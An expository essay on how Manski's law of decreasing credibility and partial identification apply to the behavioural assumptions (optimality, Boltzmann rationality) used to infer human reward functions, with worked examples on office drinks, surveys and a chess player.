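# The law of decreasing credibility applied to behavioural models in reward learning

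## Reward inference and Manski's law

Reward learning is the part of machine learning in which a program infers what a person wants, usually from what the person does. The program represents those wants numerically as a reward function. Engineers use reward learning because they find it hard to write a reward function for a real task that reliably produces the behaviour they intend. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning, the best-known form of reward learning, starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

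Inferring what a person wants from what she does requires an assumption about how her wants turn into behaviour. Suppose a woman walks past a bakery every morning and never goes in. She might dislike bread, love it but keep a rule against eating it, always be late, or never have noticed the shop. No amount of watching her walk past will settle which explanation is right. Every method of reward inference therefore assumes a behavioural model, which is a function that takes a reward function and returns how a person with that reward would act. The method inverts this model to get from behaviour to reward, so a method with a different model can infer a different reward from the same walk.

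Economists have an older version of the problem, which is how to infer people's preferences from their choices. The econometrician Charles Manski recalls in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006) that his earliest published work was on this question, and he disputes economists' habit of saying that choices reveal preferences. He argues that an observed choice shows only that the person likes the chosen action at least as much as each of the others, and not how they rank the rejected actions. (Even this assumes that people choose what they prefer, which is itself a behavioural model.) Manski drew a general principle from problems like this one, the law of decreasing credibility, which holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

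### States, actions and values

Reward-learning theory usually describes a person's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the person is in one of finitely many states and takes one of finitely many actions, and the probability of each next state depends on the current state and the action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use a reward function R(s, a, s′) that gives a number to each step, where s is the state, a the action and s′ the next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

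Rewards add up over time, and later ones count for less. A reward t steps away has weight γ^t, where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now. The value Q(s, a) of an action is the total discounted reward a person can expect after taking action a in state s and then following some policy. Q*(s, a) is that value when the person acts as well as possible from the next step on.

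With Q* in hand, two behavioural models take a line each:

- Optimality: in every state the person takes only actions with the highest Q*.
- Boltzmann rationality: the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β·Q*(s, a)), where a higher β (beta) means fewer mistakes.

If β is 1 and one action is worth one unit more than another, a Boltzmann-rational person takes the better action about 2.7 times as often as the worse one. An optimal person never takes the worse one. Both models need a discount function, which sets the weight given to a reward according to how far off it is. Researchers usually assume this function is known and equal to γ^t.

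A behavioural assumption is the set of models that the analyst allows, which can contain one model or many. "Boltzmann-rational with β equal to 2" allows only one model, so it is a stronger assumption than "Boltzmann-rational with some β", which allows a model for every positive value of β.

### What more data cannot settle

An analyst who watches a person for an afternoon will see few visits to most states, and so will estimate the person's action probabilities badly. This is statistical error, and it shrinks with longer observation. The analyst has an identification problem if several reward functions could have produced the person's policy, even when the analyst knows that policy exactly.

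The economist Tjalling Koopmans made this separation formal in 1949. In a passage quoted in Manski (2026), *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Koopmans assumes that the analyst knows the whole probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample supplies, and asks what is still unknown. In reward inference, the policy takes the place of that distribution. Skalse and colleagues work in this infinite-data limit throughout and leave small data sets to others. The limit makes the method look better than it would in practice, where analysts have limited data as well as the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data. In *Acceptance speech*, given for a BBVA Foundation Frontiers of Knowledge award, Manski (2026) complains that researchers measure the imprecision that disappears in large samples and assume away the weakness of the data.

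Missing survey answers show the difference with very little arithmetic. A survey puts a yes-or-no question to a random sample. Of the people in it, 80% answer, and half of those say yes. What share of the population would say yes? The share is an average over the people who answer and the people who stay silent:

P(yes) = P(yes | answers) × P(answers) + P(yes | silent) × P(silent)

P(yes) = 0.5 × 0.8 + P(yes | silent) × 0.2

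The survey gives every number on the right except P(yes | silent), which could be anything from 0 to 1. The population share therefore lies between 40% and 60%. Manski's *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) gives the general form of this bound, whose width always equals the share of people who do not answer. A survey ten times as large with the same response rate would leave the bound unchanged.

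The interval from 40% to 60% is the identified set, which contains every value that would be consistent with the data and the assumptions if the data were unlimited. Because this set is smaller than the full range from 0 to 100% but larger than a point, the survey partially identifies the share. An analyst can achieve point identification, where only one value remains, by assuming that the silent people resemble the people who answered. Half of them would then say yes too, and the population share would be exactly 50%. Statisticians call a version of this assumption "missing at random". An intermediate assumption, that between 30% and 70% of the silent people would say yes, gives an identified set from 46% to 54%.

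The same survey has now yielded three answers, which differ only because their assumptions differ. The survey cannot show which assumptions are right, because it has no data on the people who did not respond. Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, calls such assumptions nonrefutable and observes that an analyst can, as a matter of logic, hold one forever.

In real polls, nonresponse can be much higher than a fifth of the sample. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, reanalyzed a summer 2024 New York Times/Siena College national poll. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 responded, a rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who named one of the two candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of sampling error of 2.5 points. With no assumption about the other 98.6%, the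 estimate becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

Those two margins come from different formulas (the conventional one is a 95% interval, the other the square root of the largest possible mean squared error), but the second formula gives a margin of about 1.3 points when nonresponse is assumed to be random, so the formulas do not account for the large gap. Dominitz and Manski also tried intermediate assumptions. If between 30% and 70% of nonrespondents preferred Trump, the margin falls to 19.7 points. Under the fairly mild assumption that nonrespondents were between zero and ten points more favourable to Joe Biden than respondents were, the margin falls to 5.1 points and the estimate for Trump drops to 49.5%, which removes his lead.

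### The law and the dilemma

On the first page of the 2003 book Manski stated the law in one sentence: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." The background to it is a formula that he repeats in several works, here in the form that Manski gave it in 2011:

assumptions + data ⇒ conclusions

If the data stay fixed, an analyst can reach a stronger conclusion only by making a stronger assumption, which is harder to believe. Manski draws a dilemma from this law, in which the analyst must decide how to trade the strength of a conclusion against its credibility.

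Manski's law is not based on experiments, and Manski sometimes puts the word "law" in quotation marks. He also leaves credibility undefined. He reports that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" and "believable" in terms of each other, and he treats credibility as subjective and a matter of degree. The law therefore offers no way to calculate how much credibility is lost by adding an assumption. It works as a caution, and the useful part is the procedure that goes with it. The analyst first asks what follows from the data with no assumptions or very weak ones, then adds stronger assumptions one at a time and observes how the identified set shrinks. People who disagree about the strong assumptions can still agree on the results obtained without them.

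The usual objection to bounds is that they are too wide to be useful. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran, who had proposed a worst-case treatment of survey nonresponse with two colleagues in 1954, later played it down for this reason. A margin of 49.3 points gives good support to Cochran's objection. Manski answers that a wide bound correctly reports how little the data and the credible assumptions support, and that an analyst who reports a single number instead has learned nothing more. This seems right as far as inference goes, but it leaves a practical difficulty. Manski's colleague Jerry Hausman told him at a conference in 1988 that clients want a point estimate.

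Reward learning has such a client built in. A program that is going to optimise a reward function needs one to optimise, so the designer has every incentive to assume whatever makes the answer unique. (There are ways to act on a whole set of rewards. Under minimax regret, which Manski favours for public policy, one picks the action whose largest shortfall from the best action, over all rewards still possible, is smallest.)

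Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, describes the dilemma as one for research with given data, and richer data may ease it without removing it. In reward learning, the natural way to enrich the data is to observe the same person in several environments. Skalse and colleagues expect this to help where adding another kind of data from the same environment mostly does not.

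### When two rewards count as the same

In reward inference, the observed policy takes the place of the survey answers, and the behavioural assumption replaces the assumption about people who did not respond. The identified set contains every reward function that some allowed model maps to the observed policy. Allowing more models can add reward functions to this set but never remove any.

Taken literally, point identification would demand that one reward function remain. That is more than anyone needs. Doubling every reward changes no decision, and neither do many changes that look far more drastic. The most important of them is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Choose any function Φ that gives a number, the potential, to each state (zero for a state in which the process has ended). Then replace the reward function R₁ with

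R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each step gains the discounted potential of the state it leads to and loses the potential of the state it leaves.

In this example, a person is in either the kitchen or the garden and can stay or move at each step, with γ = 0.9. Under R₁, staying in the garden earns 1 per step and everything else earns 0. The potential is 0 in the kitchen and 10 in the garden.

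| Step | R₁ | 0.9 × next potential − present potential | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in kitchen | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen to garden | 0 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Stay in garden | 1 | 9 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| Garden to kitchen | 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |

R₁ and R₂ rank every policy alike, although R₁ looks like a description of someone who enjoys being in the garden and R₂ looks like one of someone who loves walking into the garden, is indifferent to being there and dreads going back inside. Starting in the kitchen, going out and staying out is worth 9 under both reward functions, while never leaving the kitchen or shuttling back and forth forever is worth 0. Starting in the garden, staying is worth 10 under R₁ and 0 under R₂, and leaving for good is worth 0 under R₁ and −10 under R₂. Every total from the garden is lower under R₂ by 10, the garden's potential, so the order is the same.

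This is because the added terms cancel along any path. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same amount. Only −Φ of the first state remains, and no policy can influence that. Every action available in a given state therefore loses the same amount of value. Neither an optimal person nor a Boltzmann-rational one would behave differently under R₂, so an analyst who assumes either model could not tell which of the two rewards the person has, however much behaviour they observed.

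So "point identification" of a reward means identification up to changes of this kind, which do not change the ranking of policies. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant is another example. So is what Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward fixed. More generally, they treat an ambiguity in the data as harmless for a given purpose if any two rewards that the data cannot distinguish give the same result for that purpose.

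Whether these changes to a reward are safe depends on how the reward will be used. Potential shaping is safe only if later decisions use the same γ as the shaping formula. Redistribution is safe only while the transition probabilities stay the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that if those probabilities change, a reward that was harmlessly wrong in the old environment can imply any expected rewards for the state-action pairs where the change occurred.

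### How reward-learning theory uses Manski

Skalse and colleagues use the econometric term "partial identifiability" in their title and cite Manski's books of 1995 and 2003 for their procedure. They write that the common response to an ambiguous reward has been to add constraints until the data determine a single one. Following Manski and the econometrician Elie Tamer, they instead take the assumptions as given and describe the ambiguity that remains. Their theorems therefore state that, given an environment and a model of how the data arose, the data determine the reward up to a particular set of transformations.

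The theorems address one side of Manski's dilemma by establishing precisely how much each assumption adds to what can be inferred about the reward. Skalse and colleagues say much less about how each assumption reduces credibility. They discuss this mainly in a passage on limitations, where they grant that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational and leave the formal study of that mismatch to future work. The omission affects how one should read their ranking of data sources by ambiguity. It ranks comparisons from a judge who makes Boltzmann-distributed mistakes as more informative than comparisons from a judge who makes none, because the frequency of the mistakes shows how far apart two options are in value. The researchers warn that this result depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise, which is the part of the assumption that an analyst would find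 hardest to defend.

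## What makes a behavioural assumption stronger, and what makes it credible

Applying Manski's law to reward learning requires knowing when one behavioural assumption is stronger than another, and what it means for one to be more credible. Strength has an exact definition, but it leaves many pairs of assumptions unranked. Credibility can be defined in several ways, and the law is close to a theorem under some definitions and false under others.

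### Strength as set inclusion

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write a behavioural model as a function f from reward functions to policies. If π is the observed policy and F is the set of models that the analyst allows, the identified set is a union:

I(F) = ⋃ { R : f(R) = π }, taken over every f in F

An assumption F is stronger than an assumption G if G allows every model in F and at least one more. The identified set under F then cannot be the larger of the two, and the proof takes two lines:

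1. If R is in I(F), then some model f in F has f(R) = π.
2. That f is also in G, so R is in I(G).

*A general theory of identification* (2020) describes the same relation for statistics in general. An assumption picks out a subset of the possible states of the world, so the values a quantity can take under that assumption are a subset of those it could take before. For example, if outcomes can be any real number, so can the average of the unobserved ones, but assuming that outcomes lie between 0 and 1 restricts that average to the same range.

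The proof shows that strengthening an assumption cannot enlarge the identified set, but the set may stay the same. Suppose G includes a model in which people drink only water, regardless of what they want. If the analyst sees someone drink tea, this model contributes no rewards to the union. Dropping it from G makes the assumption stronger but leaves the identified set unchanged.

### Three drinks

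Suppose a woman at an office picks tea 60% of the time, coffee 30% and water 10%, and the analyst knows these frequencies exactly. No choice affects later ones, so the value of a drink is its reward and discounting is irrelevant.

Assume first that she is Boltzmann-rational with β equal to 1. The ratio of how often she picks two drinks is then the exponential of the difference between their rewards. She picks tea twice as often as coffee, so tea is worth ln 2 ≈ 0.69 more. She picks coffee three times as often as water, so coffee is worth ln 3 ≈ 1.10 more. The analyst cannot learn the level of the rewards, since adding 5 to all three would not change her choices, but that ambiguity is harmless.

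A weaker assumption, which I'll call the ordering assumption, is that she picks better drinks more often than worse ones, and equally good drinks equally often. It allows the Boltzmann model for every positive β, along with countless models without an exponential. The analyst can now conclude only that she likes tea best and water least.

With no assumption, F contains every function from rewards to policies. Whatever rewards the analyst proposes, some function in F maps them to the frequencies 60, 30 and 10. One such function describes a person who most often drinks what she likes least. The analyst therefore can't infer anything about the person's rewards from the frequencies.

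| Assumption | What follows about her rewards |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Ordering | Tea above coffee, coffee above water |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | Tea 0.69 above coffee, coffee 1.10 above water |

The gaps between rewards matter when someone has to act on them. Suppose a helper can bring her a coffee or press the button on a faulty machine that gives tea or water with equal chance. With water set at 0, the Boltzmann analyst puts coffee at 1.10 and tea at 1.79, so the machine is worth 0.90 on average and the helper should bring coffee. The ordering analyst can't tell which option is better, because rewards of 10 for tea, 1 for coffee and 0 for water also fit the ordering assumption, and they make the machine worth 5 on average. If β were left open, the Boltzmann analyst could infer only the ratio of the gaps, but that would still be enough to settle this case. Both analysts agree that the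 helper should bring tea rather than water.

### Optimality and Boltzmann rationality are not nested

If we now assume that she is exactly optimal, she takes only drinks with the highest reward. She takes all three at one time or another, so their rewards must be equal.

Under this assumption, we can infer nothing from her picking tea six times as often as water. Skalse and Abate point out that the optimal policies for a given reward include every way of spreading probability over the optimal actions. Optimality is therefore a set of behavioural models, one for each tie-breaking rule, and some of those rules produce the 60, 30 and 10 split.

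Optimality implies that the gap between tea and water is zero, while Boltzmann rationality with β equal to 1 implies that it is 1.79, so no reward function satisfies both. Neither assumption contains the other, because an optimal person never takes a worse drink and a Boltzmann-rational person sometimes does. Manski's law compares an assumption with a weaker one that includes it, so it does not rank these two. Many people would call optimality the stronger assumption because it requires more of a person. It may well be harder to believe, but that is a judgement about people and does not follow from the law.

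Skalse and Abate order models by ambiguity, which is easy to confuse with strength. They call one model less ambiguous than another if any two rewards that lead to different policies under the second model also do so under the first. This ordering compares how much an analyst would learn if each model were true, but it has no bearing on whether either is true. Two assumptions that each allow a single, different model are never nested, so neither is stronger, however much the models differ in ambiguity.

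The law becomes useful again with an assumption weak enough to cover both optimality and Boltzmann rationality. Suppose only that she never picks a worse drink more often than a better one. An optimal person satisfies this, since she never picks a worse drink at all, and so does a Boltzmann-rational one. Her choices then imply that tea is at least as good as coffee and coffee at least as good as water. This identified set contains both of the contradictory answers. Believers in either model could accept the assumption. Manski calls such common ground a "domain of consensus".

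Weakening an assumption does not always lead analysts to agree, though. Suppose an analyst assumes that the drinker chooses optimally and picks equally good drinks equally often. The drinker could then choose one drink always, two drinks half the time each, or three drinks a third of the time each. The observed frequencies match none of these patterns, so the identified set is empty and the data refute the combined assumption. The analyst must drop one of the two requirements. Keeping optimality but allowing uneven ties implies that all three drinks are equally good. If the analyst instead drops optimality and keeps even ties, no two drinks are equally good, because no two have the same frequency.

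*Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* (2020) studies this predicament in econometrics. Once the data refute a model, two weakened versions of it can each fit the data and still conflict, so an analyst who reports only one of them may mislead. The paper proposes finding all the smallest relaxations that restore consistency and reporting the union of their identified sets. In the drinks example, this means reporting that either all three drinks are equally good or no two are. That is safe to report if one of the two possibilities is right, but it gives little help in choosing which drink to make.

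### Dueling certitudes

Manski uses the term "dueling certitudes" for contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions and are each presented as certain. In March 2010, the US Congressional Budget Office predicted that the health care legislation then before Congress would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the office, predicted an increase of $562 billion. Neither gave a range. Manski observes that Holtz-Eakin disputed the office's assumptions and did not accuse it of an error in deduction. Each figure may have followed correctly from the assumptions behind it.

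A 1998 study by Manski and Daniel Nagin is closer to reward inference because its rival assumptions were behavioural models. They studied whether confining convicted juvenile offenders in residential facilities makes them more or less likely to reoffend than nonresidential treatment. Utah had detailed records of sentences and what happened afterwards, but nobody could observe what the same offenders would have done under the other sentence. Researchers had usually filled this gap by assuming that judges sentence at random among offenders who look alike in the data. Manski and Nagin first made no assumption about judges and could draw only weak conclusions. They then tried two models of how a judge decides.

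In one model, judges choose whichever sentence minimises the chance of reoffending. If so, the offenders they did not confine would have done no better in confinement, and the Utah data suggest that confining everyone would produce more crime than confining no one. In the other model, judges confine only higher-risk offenders. Those offenders would then have reoffended more often than lower-risk offenders whichever sentence they received, and the same data suggest that mandatory confinement would reduce crime. Both conclusions became stronger, but still conflicted, when the analysis also assumed that some groups of offenders respond alike to a sentence but face different sentencing rules.

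Manski and Nagin reported all of these layers, and it seems right to do the same for the drinks. Readers who have a view about judges can find the result that goes with it, and others can see how much the results depend on the assumption about judges.

Dueling certitudes are one of six practices in Manski's typology of "incredible certitude", his term for certainty that the data and credible assumptions do not support:

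- Conventional certitude is a prediction that people generally accept as true although it need not be.
- Dueling certitudes are contradictory predictions made under alternative assumptions.
- Conflating science and advocacy means choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion.
- Wishful extrapolation relies on untenable assumptions to extrapolate.
- Illogical certitude comes from errors of logic.
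- Media overreach is premature or exaggerated public reporting.

In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) describes a related habit, in which researchers who cannot credibly estimate the quantity they care about give a precise estimate of a different one.

The standard models of reward learning are close to conventional certitudes. Skalse and Abate report that most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms assume optimality, Boltzmann rationality, or a variant of optimality that adds a bonus for acting randomly. They add that these models are well known to be misspecified in most applications. So researchers rely on the assumptions by convention without generally believing them. This differs a little from Manski's example of budget forecasts, which the press largely took at face value.

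### Credibility as probability

Manski does not define credibility. He suggests that predictions are credible if they rest on well-supported assumptions and sufficient data, but he calls this superficial because it leaves open what "well-supported" and "sufficient" mean. The obvious way to make the idea precise is to treat an assumption's credibility as the probability that the true behavioural model is among those it allows.

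On that reading, the law follows from the rules of probability. If G contains every model in F, then G is true whenever F is, so F cannot be more probable than G. The two are equally probable if the additional models in G have probability zero. Manski's wording, that credibility "decreases" with strength, is therefore slightly too strong, and "never increases" would be exact.

The law of decreasing credibility requires very little of probability theory. Friedman and Halpern, in *Plausibility Measures* (2013), study a much more general family of measures, whose values need not be numbers. Their one substantial requirement is that a set is never more plausible than a larger set containing it. Ordinary probabilities meet this requirement, as do rankings of events by how surprising they would be. According to *Conditional Plausibility Measures and Bayesian Networks*, so does every standard way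 of representing uncertainty. The same paper allows two sets to be incomparable, and optimality and Boltzmann rationality can fairly be called incomparable for someone with no view on which is likelier. An analyst who assigns them probabilities can compare them, but the comparison comes from her opinion of how people behave.

The law is about the credibility of inferences. An inference is at least as probable as the assumption it follows from, and can be more probable. Suppose an analyst who has seen the drinks data gives probability 0.3 to Boltzmann rationality with β equal to 1 and 0.7 to the ordering assumption, which includes it as a special case. Given the data, the ordering assumption implies that tea is better than coffee, so she must give that conclusion at least 0.7. She may give it more, since tea could also be better under a model that violates the assumption. The law still holds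 for the conclusions, because a smaller identified set can never be more likely to contain the true rewards than a larger set that contains it.

The law depends on defining strength by inclusion. Measuring strength by how much an analyst learns would let her compare any two assumptions, but it would make the law false. For example, if the analyst assumes that the woman picks better drinks less often, she can infer the order of the woman's preferences, with water best and tea worst, but not the size of the gaps between them. Boltzmann rationality lets her infer the gaps too, so it is more informative, yet hardly anyone would find it less believable than the idea that people mostly drink what they dislike.

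### Agreement, evidence and simplicity

Credibility might instead mean agreement among experts. If those experts are logically consistent, anyone who accepts Boltzmann rationality also accepts the weaker ordering assumption. The law then holds in the sense that at least as many experts accept the ordering assumption as accept Boltzmann rationality.

In practice, agreement is often about what people use, and by that measure a stronger assumption can be more credible than a weaker one, contrary to the law. Far more algorithms assume Boltzmann rationality than a bare ordering assumption. Similarly, members of Congress from both parties used the Congressional Budget Office's single figures. When Manski suggested that the office publish a low and a high figure instead, Holtz-Eakin told him he expected Congress to be highly displeased. A range is a weaker claim than a single number inside it, and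 so more likely to be true, but the single number was more widely accepted. Manski warns that consensus does not imply truth, so he is unlikely to want credibility defined this way.

Evidential support is a more serious alternative. A precise assumption makes risky predictions, and when they come true the evidence favours it more than it favours a vague one. Suppose the woman had earlier rated the drinks on a scale that the analyst trusts, and that the Boltzmann model with β equal to 1 used those ratings to predict 60, 30 and 10. Before watching her, the analyst gives Boltzmann rationality probability 0.1 and the ordering assumption, which includes it, 0.5. She thinks frequencies this close to the prediction would occur with probability 0.9 if the Boltzmann model were true and 0.1 otherwise. After she observes them, Bayes' rule gives:

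- Boltzmann rationality: 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.50, up from 0.10
- Ordering: (0.09 + 0.04) / 0.18 ≈ 0.72, up from 0.50

The evidence raised the probability of the stronger assumption fivefold and that of the weaker one by less than half. The law therefore fails here if credibility means how much the evidence raised an assumption's probability, but it holds if credibility means how probable the assumption now is, since 0.50 is still below 0.72. Without the ratings, the frequencies would not have tested the Boltzmann model, because for any three positive frequencies there is a set of rewards that makes the model fit them exactly.

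Some philosophers think simplicity also makes an assumption more credible. Manski quotes Richard Swinburne, who holds that, other things being equal, the simplest available explanation of the phenomena is the most likely to be true. Manski replies that "simplicity" is vague and that he knows of no serious foundation for the belief. The law would hold even if Swinburne were right. His principle might favour the Boltzmann formula over a rival formula for the same behaviour, but it cannot make the formula more probable than the ordering assumption, which is true whenever the formula is.

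In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) let a decision maker give each possible state of the world a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1, a term from fuzzy set theory. They considered "degree of credibility" but rejected it because "credibility" has no agreed interpretation. Degrees of membership need not add up to one, so an analyst could raise the degree for the Boltzmann model from 0.5 to 0.8 without lowering the degree for optimality.

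Dominitz and Manski attach these degrees to single states, but the law is about sets of states, so an analyst who wanted to use both would need a rule for combining the degrees. Whether the law holds depends on the rule. Suppose the Boltzmann model has a credibility of 0.8 and one version of optimality has 0.2. If an assumption is as credible as its most credible member, then allowing both models scores 0.8, the same as allowing Boltzmann alone, and the law holds. If an assumption's credibility is the average of its members', then allowing both scores 0.5, so the weaker assumption is less credible than Boltzmann alone and the law fails.

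People probably judge by something like the average when they feel that a very weak assumption is unrealistic because it allows so many absurd models. Including absurd models weakens the conclusions that follow from an assumption, but it doesn't make the assumption less likely to be true. Dominitz and Manski describe this weakening as a real drawback. Someone who fails to use credible information, a failure they call nihilism, will keep considering actions she should have ruled out, just as someone who assumes too much will rule out actions she should have kept. An analyst who assumes nothing about the woman cannot tell the helper to prefer tea to water. One who insists on the exact Boltzmann gaps rules out the faulty machine, which would be a mistake if her rewards were really 10, 1 and 0. Dominitz and Manski advise aiming for a realistic set of possibilities, but concede that this only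 moves the vagueness into the word "realistic".

### If every simple model is false

If credibility means probability, the law can become trivial. Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic behavioural model will ever be wholly free of misspecification, since a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. A careful analyst might therefore assign probability zero to both exact optimality and exact Boltzmann rationality, whatever the value of β, which would make the 0.3 in the earlier example too high. The law would then amount to the claim that zero is not greater than zero.

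The usual reply is that these assumptions are meant only as approximations. Dominitz and Manski note that empirical researchers often say this without formalising it. They point to a method that Manski developed with John Pepper for doing so in studies of capital punishment and handgun laws. To estimate the crime rate that a state would have had without a new law, researchers might assume that the rate would have stayed the same, matched another state's, or changed by as much as another state's did. Each assumption gives a single estimate. The three estimates usually differ, and all of them may be wrong. Manski and Pepper replaced "equal" with "different by at most δ", where the analyst chooses δ, and got a range of estimates.

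The same device works for the drinks. Assume that for each pair of drinks the gap in reward lies within δ of the gap that the Boltzmann model with β equal to 1 implies. When δ is 0 this is the exact model. As δ grows, conclusions drop out one at a time:

| Conclusion | Holds while δ is below | Odds may differ from the model's by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee is better than an even chance of tea or water | 0.20 | 1.2 |
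| Tea is better than coffee | 0.69 | 2 |
| Coffee is better than water | 1.10 | 3 |
| Tea is better than water | 1.79 | 6 |

An assumption with a larger δ allows everything that one with a smaller δ allows, so the law applies to the whole family. The law also now has some content, because the probability that the assumption is true can rise above zero as δ grows. The advice about the faulty machine requires the model to be nearly right, while the preference for tea over water follows even if the model is only very roughly right. Optimality can be loosened too, by assuming that she picks only drinks within some distance ε of the best. The two loosened assumptions contradict each other unless δ and ε add up to at least 1.79, so calling both approximately true does not by itself reconcile them.

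The analyst still has to choose δ, and the data help less with this in reward inference than in some econometric problems. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) gradually relaxes an exact assumption of statistical independence until it reaches the bounds that hold with no assumption. In one of its examples, the data contradict the exact assumption and fit only once it is relaxed by at least 0.1. The drinks data set no such minimum, because they fit the Boltzmann model perfectly when δ is 0 and would do so even if the model were badly wrong. The analyst therefore has to choose δ using other evidence about people or her own judgement.

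A tolerance also helps only if the truth lies near the model. In case it does not, Dominitz and Manski add a residual state, which stands for whatever nobody has yet proposed. In their example, Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent modelled the US central bank as weighing three theories of the economy from the end of 1959 onwards. Economists had not yet developed two of these theories, so Cogley and Sargent gave each a starting probability of 0.01. Dominitz and Manski think it would have been more accurate to place both in the residual. Some of the models that would best explain people's choices may likewise not have been developed yet.

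## What behaviour reveals with no assumption about rationality

The weakest behavioural assumption allows every behavioural model. In the example of the office drinks, an analyst who assumed only this learned nothing about the woman's rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the same holds for any behaviour in any environment. They also argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

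Nora, a hypothetical chess player, nearly always loses at her club. The other members think that she wants to win and isn't very good. An analyst who allows every behavioural model also has to consider stranger explanations. She may want to lose and know how to, she may want to win but have a defect that makes her choose the worst move for that aim, or she may move out of habit, with her wants having no effect on her play. A friend who whispered good moves to her would help her if she wants to win but frustrate her if she wants to lose.

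### Every reward fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann call a behavioural model a planner, and describe a person as a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function. They assume the analyst knows the environment and the person's policy π perfectly. A pair is compatible with π if p(R) = π, meaning a person with that planner and reward function would behave exactly as this person does.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, so the identified set contains every reward function. We can infer almost as little about Nora's planner from her games, since they rule out only planners that would not produce those games under any reward.

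Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, and most of their argument concerns three particular pairs. Let R_π be the reward function that gives 1 to the action the person takes in each state and 0 to every other action.

| Pair | Planner | Reward | What it implies about Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π | She likes making exactly the moves she makes |
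| Anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π | She dislikes every move she makes, and makes it for that reason |
| Indifferent | Returns π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing |

The suggestion that Nora is good at losing does not fully fit her play, because someone good at losing would lose faster than she does. R_π avoids this problem by rewarding the moves she actually makes, including the occasional good one.

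The anti-rational pair is an instance of a more general construction. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour, then (−p, −R) is too, because the two minus signs cancel. Every explanation of Nora's play therefore has a mirror image that reverses what she wants. In the mirror image of the club's explanation, she wants to lose but is bad at choosing moves that lose. Watching her play other games would not help us tell the two apart, since they predict the same choices in every environment.

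This ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help her. Suppose that under some reward R the best way of helping scores 10, the worst scores 0, and the helper's policy scores 7. The helper's regret, which is its shortfall from the best possible score, is then 3. Under −R the same policy scores −7 and the best possible score is 0, so the regret is 7. The two regrets always add up to the gap between the best and worst scores, which is 10 here, so at least one of them must be 5 or more. Applying this to the reward with the widest gap shows that, whatever the helper does, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from Tom Everitt and colleagues.

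### Simplicity does not pick out the intended pair

Most people will find these three pairs contrived and will want to reject them for that reason. Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve preference, looks like the tool for the job. Armstrong and Mindermann make it precise with Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Their argument then runs as follows:

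1. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy, and the instruction to do this is short. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy, since otherwise the pair plus that instruction would be a shorter program for the policy.
2. A short program can build each of the three degenerate pairs from the policy. For the indifferent pair it need only say "ignore the reward and follow π".
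3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as the policy, which makes them about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

The negated pair (−p, −R) is also little more complex than (p, R), because a program can flip both signs with a few extra symbols. A preference for simplicity is therefore little help in deciding whether Nora wants to win or lose.

The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the club's explanation of Nora and every other explanation takes a million symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by assuming a "reasonable" language, in which the operations used above add at most some constant c to the length of the program. They leave the size of c to intuition, which is a gap if simplicity is meant to determine probability. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of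 length halves an explanation's probability, so even if c is only 20 bits, the odds could be a million to one in favour of the intended pair. Another reasonable language might favour the mirror image by the same 20 bits, and Nora's games give no basis for choosing between the languages.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is well above the minimum complexity. One of their arguments is that a reasonable pair has to specify human biases in detail. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that judgements of rationality vary. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of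 the same behaviour. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one division of behaviour into wants and mistakes would then take information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

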